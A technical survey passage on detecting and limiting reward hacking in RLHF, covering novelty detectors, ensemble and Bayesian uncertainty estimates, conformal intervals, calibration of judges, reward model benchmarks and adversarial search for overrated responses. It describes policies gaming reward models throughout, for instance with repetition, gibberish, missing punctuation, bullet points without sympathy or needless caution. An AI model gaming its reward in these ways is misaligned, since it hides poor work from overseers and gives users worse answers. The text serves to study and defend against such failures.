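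To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues compute μ and Σ from the reference policy's responses and then measure D for each response from the policy in training. If the representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. A response counts as an outlier if this probability is below 1%. With 128 numbers in the representation, a typical response from the reference policy lies about 11.3 from the centre, and 1% lie beyond 13.0. Because these distances are so close, a small departure from normality could change the number of false alarms considerably.

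The evidence comes from 15 datasets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Hacked responses consistently lay much farther from the centre than normal ones. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that point gave better results than a full run, with or without a KL penalty. Euclidean distance did not separate hacked responses from normal ones. Neither did Mahalanobis distance in an ordinary reward model's features, where many outliers were harmless.

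Miao and colleagues also subtracted the distance from the reward during training. They used Llama 3 as the policy and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those produced by training with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On prompts that invite harmful answers, InfoRM won 25% of comparisons and lost 27% without the distance penalty, and won 42% and lost 19% with it. On ordinary requests for help, the distance penalty raised InfoRM's wins from 63% to 71%.

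The penalty also kept the share of outliers low, but this is weak evidence that it prevented hacking, because the policy was trained to reduce the same distance that defines an outlier. GPT-4's labels are a more independent check, but its three criteria describe blatant faults, and a fluent answer with an invented fact would meet none of them.

### Prediction error

Robots and game-playing agents sometimes explore by curiosity. A small network tries to predict some property of each situation, and the agent earns a bonus where the prediction fails, because the situation is probably new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn the bonus into a penalty. Their method, called caution, has three steps:

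1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy.
2. Train a small network to predict the features that an inner layer of the reward model computes for these responses.
3. For a new response, subtract the network's squared prediction error, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the reward model's score.

Suppose that, after rescaling, one candidate has a score of 2.0 and a prediction error of 1.5, and another has a score of 1.6 and an error of 0.2. Plain best-of-n picks the first. With a weight of 1, caution subtracts the full error from each score, which gives 0.5 and 1.4, so it picks the second.

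Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then ran best-of-n, with n up to 512, on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks outside mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
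|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Detector alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination worked best and removed most of the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model to the detector halved the final accuracy. This alone does not show that the reward model was misleading, because adding noise to a useful ranking would also lower accuracy. But in the first row, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as n increased, whereas random selection would have kept it constant. Near the top of the reward model's scale, a higher score therefore meant a lower chance of being right. BIG-Bench Hard is outside this reward model's domain of validity for best-of-512, and a developer would do better to ignore its scores there than to give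 them less weight.

It is less clear why the detector did so well. One GSM8K response reasoned at length, reached a wrong answer and omitted the required final line. The reward model ranked it first of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but not all follow the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from favouring the right format. It would be useful to compare the detector with a simple rule that discards badly formatted answers.

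All the candidates in best-of-n answer the same prompt, so an unfamiliar prompt that raises every candidate's prediction error by the same amount does not change the ranking. The results on the two harder sets therefore show that the detector can rank responses to unfamiliar prompts, but not that it would detect that the prompts are unfamiliar.

The choice of target and predictor strongly affects the results. Predicting the features of a random network, as earlier curiosity methods did, gave at most 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512. Larger predictors fit the reward model's features more closely, but this made them worse detectors, as in Li and colleagues' example, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. Selecting answers with them gave 78% to 80%, against 81% to 82% with small predictors.

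### New but right, familiar but wrong

All these methods assume that unfamiliar inputs are the ones a reward model gets wrong. The percentages below for supported and unsupported responses come from Dai and colleagues, and the examples come from several experiments.

| | Reward model right | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 75.9%: a correct, properly formatted solution to a school mathematics problem | 24.1%: a high score for fluent, internet-like text that ignores the instruction |
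| **Unfamiliar** | 58.1%: a correct choice between two summaries in French | 41.9%: a high score for a repetitive answer that emerged during training |

Novelty predicts the reward model's errors only moderately well here. If half of the pairs were unsupported, flagging them would catch 63% of the errors, but the model would have ranked most of the flagged pairs correctly. If a fifth were unsupported, flagging them would catch only 30% of the errors. Flagging correctly ranked pairs loses less useful information than it seems to, because a coin toss would also rank half the pairs correctly. If the model ranks some pairs reliably and the rest at chance, it reliably ranks 52% of supported pairs and 16% of unsupported ones.

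Some reward models handle unfamiliar inputs much better than this. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a study of 69 shifts between training and test data, found that LLaMA reward models generalized remarkably well across extreme shifts. This was partly because they favoured text that is predictable to a language model, which is often the better text. The same preference led them to score answers that resemble ordinary internet writing above answers that follow the instruction. A novelty detector would pass those answers because they scored highly for looking familiar.

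A detector also misses errors that annotators share. If annotators regularly prefer confident answers without checking them, confident errors are typical of the training data. In Wahi's five-output example, the most damaging faulty proxy overrated a worthless answer that already made up half of the system's output, so no measure of novelty would have flagged that answer.

Compression can also cause a detector to miss unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more novel than a familiar image only 54% of the time, because telling cats from trucks does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. InfoRM discards information that did not help predict its training preferences. That probably explains why its outliers are more meaningful than an ordinary reward model's,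 but it is a risk if the discarded information matters later. For example, an answer full of invented citations could then have the same representation as one with real citations.

Keeping more features does not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues computed the distance using only the features most useful for spotting one kind of novel image, detection of that kind improved by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen for one kind could make detection of other kinds worse, and a developer does not know in advance which kind will appear.

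Penalizing novelty can also suppress good answers. A policy that finds a shorter proof or a clearer way to explain a diagnosis has left the familiar region, and the penalty applies even if the result is better. The mathematical proof that caution beats plain best-of-n excludes this possibility. It assumes a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right along familiar directions and true quality does not depend on unfamiliar ones, so novelty can add error to the score but never improve the response.

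If a reward model's error closely tracked distance from the training data, developers could state the distance at which the model breaks down, as physicists can state the energy at which Fermi's theory does. Results from image classifiers are not encouraging. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) compared altered versions of a standard set of test images. Two versions lay at almost the same distance from the training images (223.4 and 224.0), but the classifier's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other.

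Another option is to detect reward hacking directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a probe that compares a model's average internal activity when it is hacking its reward with its activity when it is not. Although derived from coding tasks, the probe also helped to reduce hacking in ordinary language tasks. Such a probe need not treat novelty as a fault, but it requires examples of hacking, whereas novelty detectors need only ordinary responses. The researchers leave models trained to evade the probe for future work.

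### Thresholds and missing training data

Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common novel inputs are. LeVine and colleagues' detector caught 28.5% of translated responses at this threshold. If 100 of 10,000 responses were translations, it would flag about 28 of them along with 495 ordinary responses, so roughly one alarm in 18 would be correct. If half of the responses were translations, 85% of the alarms would be correct.

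A novelty threshold also does not show how wrong the scores are beyond it. InfoRM's 1% cut-off, for example, means only that 1% of the reference policy's own responses lie farther out. To turn it into a boundary of validity, a developer would have to collect human judgments at several distances and find where the error exceeds an acceptable level. The result would hold only for the kinds of novelty in that sample.

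Developers often do not release a reward model's training data, so people who download the model cannot compare new inputs with that data. LeVine and colleagues gave this as a reason for using only the model's scores. In place of the training data, Yu and colleagues use the policy's own responses, and Miao and colleagues use those of the reference policy. This substitution is reasonable when annotators compared responses from that same policy or a similar one. Otherwise the detector measures distance from the policy's usual behaviour rather than from the responses annotators judged. For example, if the policy drafts contracts, the detector would treat ordinary contracts as familiar even if the reward model was trained only on chat replies.

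For distance methods, the developer of a reward model could fix this without releasing any text, because the detector needs only the mean and covariance matrix of the training representations. For InfoRM's 128-number representations, these total 8,384 values.

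## Estimating the reward model's own uncertainty

A novelty detector measures how unusual a response is, but a developer usually wants to know how wrong the reward model's score might be. One approach is to estimate the model's error along with each score. If the estimates were reliable, the domain of validity would consist of the responses whose estimated error was within the developer's tolerance.

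### Missing data and divided opinion

A reward model may predict that 50% of people will prefer a response either because people are evenly split or because its training data had too few similar pairs to estimate the preference. More data would remove the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the first.

Several models trained on the same task can help separate the two. Let p be the probability, according to one of the models, that a rater will choose response a. If we code the choice as 1 or 0, its variance splits into two parts:

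total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part estimates disagreement among raters, and the second measures disagreement among models. If every model predicts 50%, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If half predict 5% and half predict 95%, they are 0.0475 and 0.2025. The average prediction and the total variance are the same in both cases, but only the second case suggests a lack of data.

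Epistemic uncertainty bears directly on validity because it concerns how far a prediction may be from the correct one. Divided opinion matters because a single score for a divided population may describe nobody's preference, but the prediction can still be correct, as 50% is for an evenly split pair.

Researchers do not always separate a reward model's uncertainty from disagreement among people. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the same training method with measures of each. In one experiment, it measures uncertainty by the variance across ten reward models. In others, it asks a language model to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores, wider where people would disagree. With this second measure, the training method discourages controversial responses even if the reward model has estimated average opinion correctly.

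### Training the same model several times

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The spread of their scores is the uncertainty estimate. Training and running five full models takes about five times as much compute as one. The method assumes that the models make at least partly different errors.

Reward models trained with identical settings can still disagree. The ten models that Banerjee and colleagues trained gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. In an earlier experiment, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each of them five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with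 a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made their rankings diverge further, so disagreement can signal that a policy is leaving the domain of validity.

The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores complicates the measurement. Suppose one model gives two responses 5 and 6, and another gives them −2 and −1. Both models prefer the second response by one point, but their scores are far apart, and the second model always gives the lower score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

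Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores of five reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. They followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels to simulate annotator disagreement. With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 draws (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or the variance-penalized mean did not.

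Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance rule reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when the members came from different pretraining runs, but even these did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Combining the members' scores did not prevent these problems because all the members had similar faults.

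Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. If J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)·ρ) / J

An ensemble of J reward models whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ) independent models. For four real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number for the four models may be higher than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error that all the models share.

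Optimization amplifies the error that remains after averaging the models' scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the score of the response selected by best-of-n exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the mean score. With σ = 1 for each model and n = 100, this limit is 3.0 for one model and 1.5 for four models with independent errors. If correlated errors make the four models equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones, the limit is 2.5.

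The spread of an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Each score is the response's true quality plus that member's error. If we add 3 to the true quality and subtract 3 from every member's error, the scores stay the same, so they cannot distinguish an excellent response from a mediocre one that every member overrates by 3 points. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgment or an exact check, can do so. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly shows that when members share a bias, the ensemble's policy converges to the best policy for the biased average.

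In a test by Afrin and Shihab, more elaborate ways of combining reward model scores did not differ reliably from taking the plain mean. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and five other rules ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 36.7%. The ensemble did beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the sampled answers were correct, so the test had little statistical power to distinguish the rules.

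Disagreement can also predict error poorly within the ordinary range of inputs. As Afrin and Shihab report, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using disagreement to choose what to label worked no better than choosing at random.

### Uncertainty from a single network

A Bayesian last layer avoids training several networks. It keeps the network's features fixed and treats the weights in the final sum as uncertain. The method starts from a normal distribution over possible weights, updates it with the training comparisons, and approximates the result with another normal distribution. The standard deviation of a response's score is then

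u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

where z is the response's list of features. H records how much the features differed within training pairs, plus a term for the starting distribution. With a single feature, H is the sum of its squared differences plus a constant. If the constant is 1 and the feature differed by one unit in 100 pairs, H is 101, and a response with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.10. If the feature never differed within a pair, H is 1 and the uncertainty is 1.

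Scoring takes one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix, which has about 17 million entries for 4,096 features. The estimate assumes that the features are adequate, so, like the feature-distance detectors, it can reveal a badly estimated weight but not a missing feature.

Other low-compute methods train several small output layers on one shared network, or switch off random features and record how much the score changes (Monte Carlo dropout). In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output layers on one network reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. However, features that the shared network fails to represent cannot make the output layers' scores differ.

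*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: small output layers, lightweight adapters that change every layer, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It ranked them by a score that rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The Bayesian last layer ranked first in most settings, but below the small output layers after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The size of the network, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. The study did not optimize any policies, so the ranking may not hold for the outputs of an optimized policy.

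*RewardUQ* bounds a preference by comparing the highest plausible score of one response with the lowest plausible score of the other. This can greatly overstate the uncertainty. If two responses differ by one comma, the errors in their scores are almost the same and mostly cancel in the comparison, but with an uncertainty of 1 on each score, the method still allows the difference to be off by 2. Applying the Bayesian formula to the difference between the two responses' feature vectors would avoid this.

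### Distributions and conformal intervals

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible ratings. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict quantiles, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. For that quantile, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The network predicts all the quantiles in one pass.

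These quantiles describe how ratings vary among similar training examples, largely because raters disagree. The range they give will be right for a new response only if its ratings vary in the same way. The loss does not train the model to widen the range for kinds of responses missing from the training data, so a distributional model can predict a narrow range that is wrong for them.

Conformal prediction uses held-out ratings to correct the width of the range. In its simplest form, a developer measures the gap between score and rating on 99 held-out responses and uses the 90th smallest gap as the margin on either side of every new score. The resulting range contains the new rating at least 90% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new gap is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has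 at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds however bad the reward model is, although a bad model will have wide ranges.

Pan and colleagues replaced the gap with the number of neighbouring quantile bands needed to reach the rating, so that the intervals can be wider for some responses than for others. They then tested whether the narrower half of the intervals belonged to more accurate scores:

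| Uncertainty estimate | Mean squared error, HelpSteer | Mean squared error, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 |
| Conformal quantiles | 0.387 | 0.383 |

The conformal method did best, but the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses. Pan and colleagues say that a severe shift during policy optimization may make the intervals less reliable.

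Optimization breaks exchangeability because it selects responses for their scores. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. For a single random response, the interval from 1.645 below the score to 1.645 above it contains the true reward 90% of the time. For the best-scoring of 10 responses, the interval contains it only if all ten errors are below 1.645, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. For the best of 100, the probability falls to 0.6%, although the reward model and the width of its intervals haven't changed.

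The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so it has the same weakness as average error. Intervals can have 90% coverage overall and still miss every time on a type of response that makes up 5% of the data.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for the changing policy. A language-model judge sorts each response into one of a limited number of "judgment states". At every training step, a classifier compares the policy's current responses with the original ones and estimates how much more common each state has become. The method then weights each state's held-out errors accordingly. When a state was very rare in the original data, the interval can widen to the whole reward scale, which is uninformative but correct.

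In a small test where GPT-2 picked the best of several candidates, nominal 90% intervals contained the true reward 93% of the time during training. The method can correct for a changing mix of responses if every state the policy reaches was possible in the original data and the relation between judgment state and true reward stays roughly the same. Reward hacking can violate the second condition and make the correction fail, because a policy may learn to write bad responses that the judge puts in the same state as good ones.

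### How much to subtract

Pessimism lowers a reward where the model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects the three rules Coste and colleagues tested. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, such as the scores from an ensemble. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price of β for every nat of divergence. The pessimistic reward is

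minimum over Q of: E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The problem mirrors the one for the optimal KL-penalized policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. The quantity to be minimized equals β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z, where Q* is p reweighted by exp(−r/β) and Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and

pessimistic reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

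mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − ...

As β grows, the result approaches the mean. Keeping only the first two terms of the expansion gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if p is normal. For K members with lowest score m, the exact result always lies between m and m + β·log K, so it approaches m as β approaches zero.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

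| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −14.60 |

At β = 1, the variance rule gives too high a score because it does not account for how far the two lowest scores lie below the rest. At β = 0.2, it gives −2.60, which is below every member's score, so no weighted average of the members could produce it. The rule is a truncated series expansion, but adding more terms would not fix this because, for this ensemble, the series converges only when β is above about 0.87.

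Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two need not be equal. This can make the deduction much larger than the reward itself. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Agnihotri and Kapoor used, a standard deviation of 0.1 among ensemble members would lower a reward between 0 and 1 by 5. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n with λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

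Hahami and colleagues also give a second derivation, without an adversary, that yields +β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]. This formula rewards uncertainty, so probability theory alone does not require pessimism. For the ten-member example, it gives 1.79 at β = 1. The argument for pessimism is that optimization favours overrated responses. However, pessimism lets two mistaken members block a good response, and it offers no protection when all ten members make the same mistake.

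Banerjee and colleagues made the KL penalty larger for responses on which the reward models disagreed, rather than lowering the reward. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 without it, then judged the results with a larger reward model. The share of policies that did worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%, while the average reward did not change significantly. In the theory behind the method, each response's weight depends on its score divided by the score's variance, so adding a constant to every score changes the policy, which is a flaw when the scores have no absolute zero.

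*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the policy later trains on its own responses. When the hacking came from out-of-distribution responses, keeping the policy close to its reference did not make it safer afterwards, contrary to a common assumption.

### Calibration while the policy changes

Physicists check their 68% error intervals by counting how often these contain the right answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor made a similar check on a judge during training, using all 25,600 responses from their main mathematics run. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Before training, they had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models by fitting two numbers, a and b:

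calibrated log-odds = a · (raw log-odds) + b

They then left a and b unchanged. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.074. A comparison judge that used the same language model's ordinary next-token probabilities and the same calibration procedure had an error of 0.141. Throughout the 100 steps, the first judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking. This is good evidence that calibration can carry over to a new policy, though it comes from only one short run in mathematics.

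The judge did worse in a second run, on 1,758 problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. It gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were, and the calibration error rose to 0.11. It still gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time.

A change in the proportion of correct answers may explain much of the gap. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If correct and wrong answers each looked the same as before and only their proportions changed, the odds of being correct should fall by a factor of

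(0.17/0.83) / (0.36/0.64) ≈ 0.36

An answer that the judge rates at 50% should then get 27%. The fitted numbers a and b cannot adjust for this because they contain no information about the new proportion. The same effect would make the judge too cautious when a policy is usually right, which fits its slight underconfidence in the main run.

Only 74% of the computer programs that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it cannot detect rare cases that make the program fail. Refitting a and b on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but refitting cannot help the judge detect those cases.

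An uncertainty estimate therefore has a domain of validity too, and it can be unreliable on the same inputs as the reward model. The judge was overconfident on the hard problems, where the policy was usually wrong and a warning would have been most useful. A cut-off based on its stated probabilities would have let through more wrong answers than the developer intended. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed an answer key to find this problem, because the judge's outputs did not reveal it.

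Good calibration would not have been enough either. A judge that gave every hard answer a 17% probability of being correct would have had no calibration error, but it could not have told a correct answer from a wrong one.

A small number of fresh labels on the current policy's answers can reveal an error of this size. With 100 labelled answers and a true accuracy of 17%, the standard error is about 4 points, so an average stated confidence of 28% would be noticeably too high. But a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses.

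## Testing where a reward model fails

A developer can look for a reward model's errors by comparing its scores with judgments from a more trusted source, such as people, an answer key or a stronger model. This can expose errors that can't be seen from the reward model's scores alone, such as the judge's overconfidence on hard mathematics problems. The conclusions a developer can draw depend on which inputs they check.

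### What a clean test can certify

Suppose a developer checks n independent random responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from −log 0.05, which is about 3.0. A test of 100 responses with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 3%, and a test of 3,000 with no failures rules out rates above 0.1%. A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer would need to check three million responses and find no failures.

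The calculation assumes that the trusted source detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, a larger sample won't reveal that kind.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the developer sampled. If the 3,000 clean responses came from the reference policy, that policy's true failure rate could still be 0.1%. Best-of-100 sampling can raise that rate to 9.5%, and a reinforcement learning run limited to 1 nat of KL divergence can raise it to 22%. The developer can sample from the optimized policy instead, but the result goes out of date as training continues.

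### Three benchmarks

A benchmark tests every reward model on the same fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. One category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

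*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether reward models can separate substance from style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the statement false but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false statement scored 4.66. The benchmark includes short, long, and long formatted versions of each right and wrong answer. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer does.

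The leading reward model in 2024 was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons but only 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than chance. Another model did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), which suggests a preference for short answers. Reward models have since improved, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, at 91.9% on easy comparisons and 70.1% on hard ones.

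Unlike these two benchmarks, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does not assume that one answer is best for everybody. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four acceptable responses in different styles, then four prompts, each best answered by a different one of those responses. For a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

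The table compares one reward model's scores with the highest scores reported by either Zhou and Li or *Skill-RM* (2026). *Skill-RM* tested leading reward models alongside its own method, which uses Qwen3.5 language models as judges.

| Test | Guessing | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 78.2% | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| RMGAP, pairs | 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
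| RMGAP, best of four | 25% | 49.2% | 49.3% |

The same reward model is much less reliable when the right answer depends on what a particular user wants. It also gave the four responses the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time. A general language model with 235 billion parameters was nearly as accurate but ranked the responses consistently only 16% of the time.

RMGAP's 13,164 prompts come from 1,097 tasks, so they are not 13,164 independent samples. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts on following precise instructions. Among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, the best score in that category is 66.3%, with a standard error of nearly 4 points.

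### Whether benchmark scores predict the result of training

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, however, those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, while those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different language model than the policy did, or because their training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than use the model itself.

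Other studies also find that benchmark scores are only weakly linked to the results of reinforcement learning. Policy quality had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with scores on the original RewardBench, and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

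A benchmark closer to the intended use can better predict how policies trained against a reward model will perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. The reward models' scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%.

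Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. They trained a copy of the same policy against each model. Both policies earned steadily more reward, but one kept improving on outside tests and the other collapsed.

Lai and colleagues looked for the difference between the reward models in the reasons they gave. In their example, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained against that model can earn reward by adding bullet points without any sympathy. On one benchmark, the reward model that led to the collapse gave a bad reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other.

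Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The models were few and related, and they had trained some of them to give better reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and marked the answers, so the measure depends on that model's judgment. The measure cannot be applied to scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

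A likely explanation for the gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning is where the responses come from. Other language models wrote the benchmark responses before anyone had optimized against the reward model under test. Best-of-16 also chooses among fairly ordinary responses, so the benchmark represents these well. Reinforcement learning moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and a fixed benchmark contains few of these.

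### Searching for failures

Developers can search directly for responses that a reward model overrates. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Such a large disagreement suggests that the response is unusual and that the first model is overrating it. Their method, Adv-RM, keeps only the responses with the most extreme disagreement.

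Bukharin and colleagues tried it on three leading reward models. A search succeeded if the reward model preferred the new response to an ordinary one and a trusted judge preferred the ordinary one. The success rate depended on the judge:

| Reward model under test | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
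| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. When ordinary reinforcement learning was continued well past its best point, human judges found failures in only 18% to 24% of cases. A developer who had used Llama 405B as the only judge would have concluded that the second reward model was fairly robust.

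The bad responses found by the search can also be used to repair the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected answers, trained a new reward model and searched again. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, where the repaired model scored 84.0% and an ordinary one 83.3%.

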